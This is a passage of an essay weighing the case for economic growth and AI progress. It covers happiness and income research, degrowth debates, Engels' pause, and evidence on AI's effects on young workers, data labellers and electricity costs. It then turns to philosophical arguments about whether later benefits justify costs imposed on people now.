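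A reader commenting on *This Can't Go On* at the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that this limit per atom is an intuitive judgement. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky grants that he hasn't proved it. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each having a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2 percent a year would get us there in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to be some 20 billion times better. It's hard to believe that anything could be that good, but the argument leaves room for centuries, and perhaps millennia, of growth in value.

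That room is more useful to Cowen, who counts leisure as wealth, than to e/acc. If people can become better off without using more energy, a civilisation that stayed at 20 terawatts could keep making progress, and e/acc's founders would have to explain why it should use more. They might say that the extra energy would support more conscious beings or longer lives. Those would be good reasons, and they don't depend on any tendency of matter to dissipate energy.

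## Has growth made people better off, and who paid for it?

Cowen and Crawford want growth for what it does for people, and the record of the last two centuries mostly supports them. In 2013, Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected death rates from past societies and found that nearly half of all children used to die before puberty. The United Nations estimates that about 93 in every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990, and about 37 in 2023. Global life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for prices. Their number fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025, even as the world's population grew by nearly three billion.

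Economic growth doesn't explain all of this. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries at several dates. He found that people in the 1960s lived longer than people with the same income had in the 1930s, and estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the worldwide gain between those decades. Most of the rest came from advances such as vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. These are technological progress, but many are cheap. A mixture of sugar, salt and clean water has saved tens of millions of children from dying of diarrhoea, and it adds almost nothing to GDP.

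Poverty depends on growth more directly. China's poor became less poor mainly because China's economy grew, while average income in Madagascar is lower than it was in 1960 and most people there are still extremely poor. The longer history is more contested. Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel argued in 2023 that wages and heights fell in many regions as European powers drew them into the world economy, and that lasting improvement there began only in the twentieth century. If they are right, some of the poverty that growth later relieved had been caused by an earlier stage of growth.

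### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that, within a country, richer people said they were happier than poorer people. But Americans as a whole reported no lasting rise in happiness between 1946 and 1970, although they had become much richer. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If everyone gets the same pay rise, nobody moves ahead of their neighbours. Easterlin and his colleagues later examined 37 countries over periods of 12 to 34 years and found no significant link between a country's long-run growth and its change in happiness. In China, income per person roughly quadrupled in the two decades after 1990, but life satisfaction was no higher at the end.

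Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with much more data, including a Gallup poll of over 130 countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as a similar income gap would predict within one country. If only relative income mattered, the difference between countries should have been much smaller. They also found that satisfaction generally rose as countries' economies grew, though not in the United States. In 2013 they reported finding no income above which the benefit stopped.

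A related dispute concerned people's moods. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotions improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth then used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no such plateau. Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral referee, and the three published the result in 2023. They found a plateau only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, whose mood stopped improving at around $100,000. For most people, mood kept improving with income, and among the happiest it improved faster above that level. Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because most of their respondents already gave the most cheerful answers available, so the survey was much better at measuring degrees of unhappiness than degrees of happiness.

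But income had only a small effect on mood. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. A fourfold difference in income affected mood less than a third as much as a headache did, according to the paper.

The study also compared richer and poorer people during the same period, so it can't show whether everyone feels better when everyone gets richer, which was Easterlin's original question. More than five years after winning, Swedish lottery winners are still more satisfied with their lives, which is good evidence that money itself helps. But the winners also became richer than their neighbours, so this doesn't answer Easterlin's question either.

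### How a logarithm lets both sides claim support

Most of these studies fit the same curve, in which well-being W depends on the logarithm of income y:

W = a + b ln(y)

Here a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the surveys. On this curve, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Stevenson and Wolfers estimate b at very roughly 0.35 standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely people's answers vary). A doubling therefore adds 0.35 × ln 2, or about a quarter of a standard deviation.

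Supporters and critics of growth agree on the curve relating income to well-being, but supporters look at percentage gains in income and critics look at dollar gains. Supporters can point out that the curve never goes flat. An economy that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, and each doubling adds as much to well-being as the last. Critics can point out that each doubling takes twice as many dollars as the last. An extra $1,000 adds 35 times as much to the well-being of someone living on $1,000 as to that of someone living on $50,000.

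The curve can also explain why national happiness may seem not to rise as the economy grows. Suppose that GDP per person doubles but the typical household's income rises by only 20 percent, because most of the gain goes to people at the top. The formula then predicts that the household's happiness will rise by 0.35 × ln 1.2, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which a survey could easily miss. Easterlin would then be right that growth had done little for most people's happiness, but his explanation would be wrong.

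I think the happiness evidence clearly favours growth in poor countries. In rich ones, it supports Cowen's concession that the case for growth from well-being alone is modest. The strength of that case also depends heavily on who gets the money.

### How much production would be enough?

If extra income does so much more for the poor, how much would the world have to produce for everyone to live decently? Hickel and Sullivan (2024) answered by listing goods and services rather than setting an income. Their list includes nutritious food, health care, schooling, a refrigerator, a washing machine, public transport and heating or cooling. A household of four would have 60 square metres of living space and one laptop. They calculate that providing all this to 8.5 billion people would take about 30 percent of the energy and materials the world uses now.

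This result describes what would be physically possible if efficient technology were available everywhere and production went to basic needs first. It doesn't show that a world with 70 percent less production would be organised that way. The authors don't propose cutting that far, and suggest using the surplus for things like science and public luxuries. Their estimate does make it hard to argue that poverty persists because the world as a whole produces too little. A poor country may still need to grow a great deal, because surplus production in Denmark doesn't meet the needs of its people.

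The wider research on shrinking rich economies, known as degrowth, is weaker than this calculation. Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh, himself a critic of the pursuit of GDP growth, reviewed 561 studies in 2024 and classed almost 90 percent as opinion rather than analysis. Few studies used data, and even fewer used formal models. Those with data often relied on small or unrepresentative samples. However, a review of work labelled "degrowth" can miss relevant research that doesn't use the term, and the title of Hickel and Sullivan's paper doesn't include it.

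The economists Daniel Susskind and Timothée Parrique recently debated whether to keep pursuing growth. In his book *Growth: A Reckoning*, Susskind calls the pursuit of growth "new, mysterious and dangerous" but doesn't want to end it. He argues that growth comes from ideas, which people can combine without limit, so governments should use taxes, subsidies and laws to steer technology towards cleaner production. Parrique, who advocates degrowth, replies in *A response to Daniel Susskind* that rich countries that overuse the environment should democratically plan to produce and consume less.

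Parrique concedes that the degrowth literature is messy, that his proposal would be a kind of recession, and that few politicians could win an election on it. His best objection is that Susskind's speculation about growth over fifty thousand years doesn't help a country that has to reduce its environmental damage within a decade or two. He adds that Susskind discusses little except greenhouse gases. Cheaper solar panels won't stop deforestation, and replacing every petrol car with an electric one would cut carbon emissions but require more minerals.

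Parrique is less convincing on emissions themselves. Susskind cites 25 countries that cut their emissions between 2005 and 2019 while their economies grew. Parrique dismisses this partly because the chart comes from "an old blog post", but where the chart appeared has no bearing on whether emissions fell. His stronger argument is that they aren't falling fast enough.

Parrique also accuses Susskind of rejecting Easterlin's findings on the basis of four studies, three of them by the same two authors (presumably Stevenson and Wolfers). That is a fair complaint about a short passage, but it doesn't show that the two authors were wrong. Parrique then asks whether anyone can think of a need that has no limit, since people need only so much medicine or floor space. The surveys don't show such a limit for income. People do go on wanting things after they have what they need, as Parrique could reply,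 but satisfying those wants still seems to make them slightly happier.

His last argument is that if he is wrong, a country can start growing again, whereas if Susskind is wrong, we lose the biosphere. Extinction is permanent, but ten years without growth would leave an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year about 18 percent smaller than it would have been, with less money for hospitals and pensions in the meantime. Growth also might not restart when a country wants it to. In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, Naudé (2023) describes falling rates of new business formation and research productivity in the West since the 1970s, and argues that people in a stagnant economy fight over how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. He overstates his case, because slower growth is still growth, and nobody planned the slowdown or designed it to protect the poor. Still, anyone who proposes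 a planned contraction has to explain why the losers would accept it more calmly than they accepted stagnation.

### Engels' pause

Even when growth makes a country richer, most of its workers may have to wait a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90 percent and wages by 123 percent, so workers did catch up. But someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by the time the pause ended, and life expectancy at birth was only about 40. (Gregory Clark's estimates show wages rising earlier, so historians disagree about how severe the pause was.)

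Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital. The new machines made investment very profitable, but Britain didn't have enough savings to build them quickly, so a growing share of income went to the people who owned capital. They reinvested much of it. Eventually machinery per worker rose so much that employers had to pay higher wages.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tell a different story in *Power and Progress* (2023) and in a 2024 paper on the handloom weavers, who made cotton cloth by hand, often at home. Spinning machines first made yarn cheap and plentiful, which increased demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then factory owners introduced power looms, which mechanized weaving too. The weavers' earnings roughly halved between 1806 and 1820, and many families had to choose between a trade that could no longer support them and factory work with long hours and close supervision.

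Machines first raised the weavers' pay and later destroyed it, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the difference depends on what an additional worker can contribute. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 shirts a day, and the owner then buys machines that make the same number with only ten people watching them. Output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 100. But an eleventh person would have nothing to do, so the owner has no reason to offer higher wages to attract one. Wages are more likely to rise when a technology creates new tasks for people. Railways, for example, needed drivers, clerks and station staff, and increased the demand for iron and coal. Workers also need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains, and British workers had little of it before they gained legal unions and the vote.

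If Allen is right, the profits of the early mill owners paid for the machinery that later raised wages, so a shorter period of wage stagnation might have meant slower growth. On Acemoglu and Johnson's account, much of the suffering was avoidable, because different inventions or stronger unions could have spread the gains sooner. The two mechanisms are hard to separate because both may have operated at the same time and there is only one British case to study.

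Real wages in Britain also don't measure the harm to the people who suffered most for this growth. By the 1850s, British mills got most of their cotton from the American South, where enslaved people grew and picked it. Their labour made cloth cheaper for everyone who bought it.

### Young workers and AI

The power loom is a natural comparison for AI, and economists are now looking for the first workers harmed by AI among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover several million American workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10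 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing them at a higher rate. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and was absent where they mostly use it to help them work. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's account quite well.

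It is much less clear that AI caused the gap. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers grew by 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. After adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, remote work and exposure to interest rates, the difference fell to 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 points less to 3 points more, so the true difference could be zero or as large as it first appeared. The adjustment may also remove some of the real effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the jobs that employ the most graduates may also be the ones where AI replaces people.

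Other researchers think the trouble began before AI could have caused it. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the diagnosis flawed, and the Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to six months before ChatGPT's release, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). He thinks firms may see less value in hiring a beginner who will work from home. On the other side, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) finds a similar pattern in government records. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people in their early twenties fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

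If AI were keeping graduates from finding any work at all, their unemployment rate should have jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a jump in a large government survey. They compared the same summer months across years, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than during the rest of the year. The rate was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in summer 2022 and 7.8 percent in summer 2024. They found no significant increase, even when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

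These results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a graduate hoped to become a programmer and now works in a café. Her absence from an exposed occupation widens the gap in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline, and that total employment of people her age fell by only about 2 percent. So the harm so far, if AI caused it, may be largely that people work in jobs they didn't train for, rather than mass unemployment. That can still be a serious loss, because people learn a profession in their early jobs.

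European evidence is divided too. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports a German index in which full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14 percent after 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. The institute that publishes the index warns that demographic change and longer education may be partly responsible. The EU agency Eurofound found that the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 17.9 to 15.9 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell from 10.2 to 8.9 percent, a slightly larger proportional drop.

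### Data workers and electricity

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had relied on workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic. They read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that a program could learn to recognise such material. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Workers told Perrigo that the material had scarred them. Sama said that they could earn up to $3.74 an hour and had access to counselling.

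This was one contract with a few dozen workers, so we can't infer from it how the many other people who label data for AI companies are treated on average. An average would be a poor guide anyway, because the harm fell on a small group with few other options, while the benefit went to hundreds of millions of users who won't have to read what those workers read.

Electricity use is easier to measure. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. AI accounted for only part of this, since data centres also support services such as video streaming and banking. The share is modest globally, but companies build data centres in clusters, and those in Ireland used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity that year.

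Other customers can end up paying for this growth. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 American states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity to meet future demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Utilities pass such costs on to households, including those that never use a chatbot. Much of the data centres' demand was only forecast, and households have to pay even if it never appears.

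### Harms that people predict

The largest harms discussed in public debate haven't happened yet. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could eventually displace 6 to 7 percent of workers, probably temporarily. Jacobs, in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*, compares these predictions with a 2025 study that found no unusual change in the mix of American jobs. Acemoglu told the Financial Times that AI developers have a strong incentive to describe their products as transformative, which is a reason to be cautious about both their warnings and their promises.

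Employers expect some harm too. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, who on balance expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, especially of beginners. They also asked managers to imagine needing more staff, and randomly varied the work to be done. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks called for judgement and knowledge of context than when they were routine. This is useful evidence about which jobs are at risk, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost one, and managers may act differently when they have a real budget and a real applicant.

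Low unemployment now doesn't refute these forecasts. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI widely enough for its effects to be detectable, and they quote Andreessen as saying that AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting until December 2025. If he is right, we can learn little from earlier data about what more capable systems will do. The rule of counting benefits and harms in the same way also applies to forecasts, so a critic who cites predictions of unemployment can't dismiss predictions of cures merely because they are predictions.

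### Benefits that people have measured

Andreessen's claim that AI will save lives already has some support in medicine. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers and left radiologists with 44 percent fewer scans to read. Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily save more lives, since some tumours would never have become dangerous, but this evidence is about as strong as any on AI in medicine.

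The best evidence on language models concerns office work. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with the chatbot finished about 40 percent faster, and independent graders rated their work higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents improved the most, while the best improved very little.

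AI helps beginners most, yet firms in exposed occupations are hiring fewer of them. Rost and Stephany point out that a firm whose junior staff can each do more may need fewer of them to do the same work. If each agent resolves 15 percent more problems, a company with a fixed number of complaints needs about 13 percent fewer agents. The remaining agents do better work, customers wait less and the owners save money, while the person who would have been hired next misses out without knowing it. If cheaper support led the company to offer much more of it, she might be hired after all. The spinning machines created more work for the weavers in a similar way, at least until the power loom arrived.

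## Can benefits to later people justify costs imposed on people now?

The British workers who lived through Engels' pause bore much of the hardship of industrial growth, and their grandchildren got most of the benefit. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), published when the pause had barely begun, the philosopher Immanuel Kant called it strange that earlier generations seem to work only for the sake of later ones, like builders who never get to live in the house. He thought this was unavoidable because human reason takes many generations to develop fully.

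Kant was asking whether history could have a purpose, not recommending that anyone sacrifice other people. The builders in his story labour "unintentionally" towards a just political order. But he also says that our own intelligent action may bring the happy time closer, so the puzzle is a practical one. A mason may choose to work on a cathedral as a gift to his grandchildren, but an official who forces him to work on it needs a justification, and Kant wrote a year later that we must never treat people merely as means.

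### The generations that paid

The Russian radical Alexander Herzen saw the revolutions of 1848 fail. In his book *From the Other Shore*, a character asks whether we really want to condemn the living to be caryatids, the carved women who hold up a building, "supporting a floor for others some day to dance on". The character goes on to call an infinitely remote goal a deception and says that a goal should be closer, such as a labourer's wage (quoted in Maden 2023, *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*).

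The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin made Herzen known to English readers as an opponent of all such sacrifices. In a 1979 essay in The New York Review of Books, he attributes to Herzen the argument that people who kill thousands today for the happiness of millions can be sure only of the killing, because nobody can predict the future well enough to promise the happiness. Berlin argued much the same in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), though he allowed that sacrifices for short-term goals may be justified when people are desperate enough.

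Herzen's own view is less clear. The blog post *The Invisible Future* (2025) points out that the speaker who objects to sacrificing the living also looks forward to a revolution in which the innocent and the guilty will perish together. Togawa's study of the book, *ゲルツェンの『向う岸から』について*, also warns against simply taking the realist in the dialogues to be Herzen. So it's safer to judge the arguments than to rely on his authority.

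Berlin's argument gets weaker as forecasts get better. Health workers who vaccinate children against measles, for example, know roughly how many lives they will save. But Herzen's speaker also has an argument that would hold even if we could predict the future perfectly. He says each period of history is an aim in itself and not a means, so we can't excuse what people suffered by pointing to what came afterwards.

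The German critic Walter Benjamin complained in "On the Concept of History" that historians sympathise with the winners. He wrote it in 1940, months before he died fleeing the Nazis. He imagined an angel who looks back at the past and sees a single catastrophe piling wreckage at his feet. The angel would like to stay and help the dead, but the storm we call progress blows him backwards into the future. Benjamin also thought that the socialists of his day had weakened the workers by telling them to fight for their liberated grandchildren, because the memory of their enslaved ancestors would have moved them more.

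Benjamin shows that we can't learn whether the gains justified the losses from a history that leaves out the handloom weavers or includes them only in an average wage. He doesn't show that the gains were too small to justify the losses. Liu's short opinion piece, *The Cost of Progress*, argues that people can also be overlooked because they are far away, using the examples of lithium mining in Chile and electronic waste in Ghana, but it gives no figures.

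### Adding up gains and losses

There are good arguments for the opposing view, which is to add up everyone's gains and losses and choose the option with the largest total. A child who will be alive in 2080 matters as much as a child alive today, so refusing a small sacrifice now that would save many lives later looks like favouring ourselves. Every road, tax and vaccination programme also leaves somebody worse off. If a government always chooses the largest total, most people who lose from one decision will gain from others, and nearly everyone may be better off over a lifetime. If it let anyone who would lose from a change block it, almost everyone would be poorer, including most of the people who blocked changes.

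In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test along these lines. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose that a new technology costs 1,000 people $20,000 a year each and gives a million people $100 a year each:

- Losses: 1,000 × $20,000 = $20 million
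- Gains: 1,000,000 × $100 = $100 million
- Net gain: $80 million

If each winner paid $20 into a fund, the fund could fully compensate the losers and each winner would still be $80 better off. The change therefore passes, even if the winners never pay anything. Kaldor thought that whether they should pay was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

The obvious complaint is that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a gain in money might be a loss in well-being. That can happen, but it doesn't always. Take the logarithmic curve that fits the happiness surveys, and suppose that the winners earn $50,000 while the losers fall from $30,000 to $10,000. In the same units of well-being, we get:

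- Gains: 1,000,000 × ln(50,100 / 50,000) ≈ 1,998
- Losses: 1,000 × ln(30,000 / 10,000) ≈ 1,099

Total well-being still rises. It would fall if the losers ended up close to destitution, for example by dropping from $22,000 to $2,000. So someone who thinks it unjust to take two-thirds of a person's income to give others $100 each can't rely on the argument that a dollar is worth more to the poor. They must object to adding up gains and losses across people.

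The monetary gains are five times the losses, so the expected total is positive if the chance of getting the gains is more than one in five. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't support the critic's objection either. Berlin's warning is strongest when the chance is below one in five, or when the people estimating it stand to profit.

The test's result also depends on who starts out with which rights, which the arithmetic cannot determine. Suppose a poor family would want $50,000 to give up its home but could raise only $5,000 to keep it, and a developer would gain $20,000 from the land. The project fails Kaldor's version of the test, because the developer could not compensate the family out of that gain. It passes Hicks's version, because the family could not pay the developer enough to give up the project.

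A government can compensate the losers from a change even when the winners will be born after the losers die. It can borrow money to pay the losers now and let later taxpayers repay the debt. Britain did this when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. It paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, mostly with borrowed money, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Taxpayers finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

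Governments often pay very little compensation. In 2016 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American places that faced more competition from Chinese imports with places that faced less. Extra government transfers replaced only about a tenth of the income that people in the harder-hit places lost. Free trade with China may well have passed the Kaldor-Hicks test even though workers who lost income, such as furniture workers in North Carolina, got little compensation.

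### Separate lives and consent

A woman who endures the dentist's drill today to avoid toothache next year benefits from her own sacrifice. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that simply adding up well-being treats a whole society as if it were one person balancing her own gains and losses. But people lead separate lives, so a weaver who goes hungry is not repaid if his hunger lets his great-granddaughter buy more shirts.

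Utilitarians can reply that they know people are separate, but that the great-granddaughter who dies of cholera because nobody built a sewer is a separate person too, and someone has to pay for a sewer. I think this shows that Rawls's point can't rule out every trade-off between people. However, a rise in total welfare still isn't an adequate justification to the person who paid.

A better answer would be that she agreed. Volunteers in medical trials accept risks for the sake of future patients, and hardly anyone thinks this wrong if the volunteers know what they are agreeing to. But requiring consent in every case would let one landowner stop a railway that thousands need. Consent is also not always enough, because people agree to terrible terms when they have nothing better. The Kenyan workers who read descriptions of child abuse for OpenAI had accepted the job. In *Rerum Novarum*, his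 1891 letter on industrial labour, Pope Leo XIII wrote that a worker who takes harsh terms out of necessity or fear of something worse is a victim of force and injustice.

Some philosophers and economists ask instead what people would have agreed to in advance. Imagine someone who doesn't know whether she'll be one of the 1,000 losers or one of the million winners. She has about one chance in a thousand of losing $20,000, and on average she gains about $80. Many people would accept that bet. The bet fairly describes a vaccine with rare side effects that nobody can predict. But the weavers already knew they were weavers when the power looms arrived, so what they would have accepted in ignorance doesn't tell us much about what they were owed.

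### Comparing one complaint with another

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a different method in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them together.

In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thinks they must free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour of Jones's pain.

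The technology in our example fails by this method, because a loser can complain about losing $20,000, while no winner can complain about missing out on more than $100. If the winners actually pay their $20 each, nobody loses anything and the objection disappears. So whether the compensation is paid matters for Scanlon, but not for Kaldor and Hicks.

The method has trouble with risk. Building the transmitter probably injured somebody, but we don't think that made television wrong. Scanlon answers that we may run such risks if we take reasonable precautions, which seems right but leaves open how much precaution is reasonable. The numbers also seem to matter when the harms are equal. If we can save either one drowning person or five, most people think we should save the five, and Scanlon allows the larger number to decide such cases.

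Scanlon's view may help supporters of progress more than they expect. Far fewer children die now than two centuries ago, and a child's complaint about dying is much stronger than a weaver's complaint about losing half his pay. Supporters can therefore point to one very large benefit instead of adding up a million small ones, but they have to show that the weaver's loss helped to save the child. Some of it may have, by helping to create a richer society with better sewers. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right that much of the loss was avoidable, some of it didn't help any child.

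Complaints from people in the distant future raise another problem. Slower industrial growth would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so most people alive in 1900 would never have been born. It's hard to see how they could complain about a slower history in which they didn't exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that effects on future people should count anyway. If he is right, morality can't depend only on individual complaints. The puzzle doesn't arise for a patient who is already ill, because she exists whether or not her cure comes in time.

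### How much should one generation save for the next?

Rawls thinks the unease that Kant and Herzen expressed is natural but misplaced, because economic benefits can flow only forwards in time, and a fact that nobody can change is not unjust. The rule that people follow in response to it can be just or unjust.

To find a fair rule, Rawls imagines people choosing how much each generation should save without knowing which generation they belong to. They would want every generation to save something, in case they turned out to live late, but wouldn't demand much from the poor, in case they turned out to live early. Rawls concludes that poor generations should save a little and richer ones more, until a society can securely maintain just institutions. After that, it has to preserve what it has but has no duty to keep getting richer. He doubts that a good society needs great wealth.

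Maximizing the simple sum of well-being would require people to give up much more. If an investment returns 4 percent a year, $1,000 saved today becomes about $50,500 in a century. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year, people will then be about 7.2 times richer, so on the logarithmic curve each dollar will do them 1/7.2 as much good. The savings still produce about seven times as much well-being as they take from people today. Unless we discount future well-being, which Cowen refuses to do, maximizing the sum requires poor people to keep giving up more for people who will be much richer than they are, a sacrifice that Rawls's rule prevents.

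Rawls admitted he couldn't say what the rate of saving should be, so his principle can't settle whether an economy should grow at 1 percent or 2 percent. But it does limit how a rich country can justify faster growth. Denmark may choose to grow faster, but its government can't tell the Danes who lose by it that they owe the sacrifice to later generations, unless those generations need the growth to keep their institutions just. Burkina Faso has a better claim to ask for sacrifices, though its people are less able to bear them.

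### People who die while waiting

Supporters of speed can also use these arguments for their own side, because delay harms people too, which is the basis of the cost-of-delay argument. If AI would bring forward a cure for a fatal disease, the people who die because of a delay have a stronger complaint than anyone who loses a job. Whether their complaint also outweighs that of someone whom the faster technology would kill depends partly on whether harming a person is worse than failing to help one.

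The philosopher Philippa Foot defended the distinction in 1984 with a pair of cases. In the first, people hurrying in a jeep to save five others from drowning leave behind one person who also needs rescuing. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the track. Most people think they may go on in the first case and must stop in the second, although going on would save five people and leave one dead in both.

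A company that releases a product it knows will injure bystanders is like the driver of the second jeep, who runs someone over to save five others. A company that takes an extra year to make the product safe is more like a rescuer who arrives late. The delay may still be wrong, since five deaths are very serious, but running someone over is harder to justify.

A regulator who bans a treatment stops other people from helping, which is harder to defend than failing to help. AIDS activists made this complaint in 1988, when they surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs. They had a good case, because the patients who wanted the drugs were the ones who would bear the risk. A ban is easier to justify when a technology would endanger other people, so the cost-of-delay argument works best for technologies whose risks fall on willing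 users, such as an AI-designed cancer drug.

Many utilitarians reject the distinction and say five deaths are worse than one, however they come about, so they would simply compare the deaths on each side.

### The Catholic critique

The Catholic Church objects both to how people share costs and to what Pope Francis, in the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), called the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating nature and people as material to control and expecting technology to solve every problem. He wrote that in an economy shaped by this paradigm, people adopt each new technology for profit, with little concern for the harm it may do. He also thought that belief in unlimited growth rests on the false idea that the Earth's goods are infinite. He praised medicine and engineering and said that nobody wanted to go back to the Stone Age, but he asked people to slow down and some parts of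 the world to accept less growth so that others could have more.

Two Vatican departments apply this to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). They welcome its uses in fields such as medicine, but warn against setting aside human dignity for efficiency. They also repeat Francis's view that technology isn't true progress if it worsens inequality and conflict instead of improving life for all humanity.

Soon after his election in 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*.

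People who don't believe in God can accept much of this critique, which overlaps with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. It also identifies a wrong that Kaldor and Hicks miss, because adding up money gained and lost doesn't reveal it. An employer, for example, can pay a man well and still treat him as a machine part.

But a paradigm is hard to test. A hospital that uses AI to help read breast scans treats the problem as technical because it largely is. And appealing to "dignity" doesn't settle what to do when a machine would put some people out of work and save other people's lives. To decide that, we still need some way of comparing what each group stands to lose.

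### What the losers could accept

Financial losses are the easiest to justify, because money can make up for them. When data centres raise household electricity bills, the people who gain are alive now, rich and easy to identify. Regulators could charge the data centres for the capacity they need, so there is no reason to leave the compensation hypothetical. This doesn't require every household to consent, as long as the regulators answer to voters.

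Lost careers are harder to compensate. Nobody can identify the graduate a firm would have hired if it hadn't bought an AI system, so a government would have to help the whole group, perhaps with training places or insurance against lower wages. The people at risk should also have a say in the terms. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for weavers, few of whom could vote.

For an injury such as the data workers' trauma, money is not enough. Workers should know beforehand what the job involves, be able to refuse it without going hungry, and get treatment if it harms them. Nobody can compensate the dead, so the most that people could reasonably accept is a small risk of death, with proper precautions, that falls mainly on those who stand to gain. No later benefit, such as cheaper shirts, could have made it acceptable to enslave people to grow cotton.

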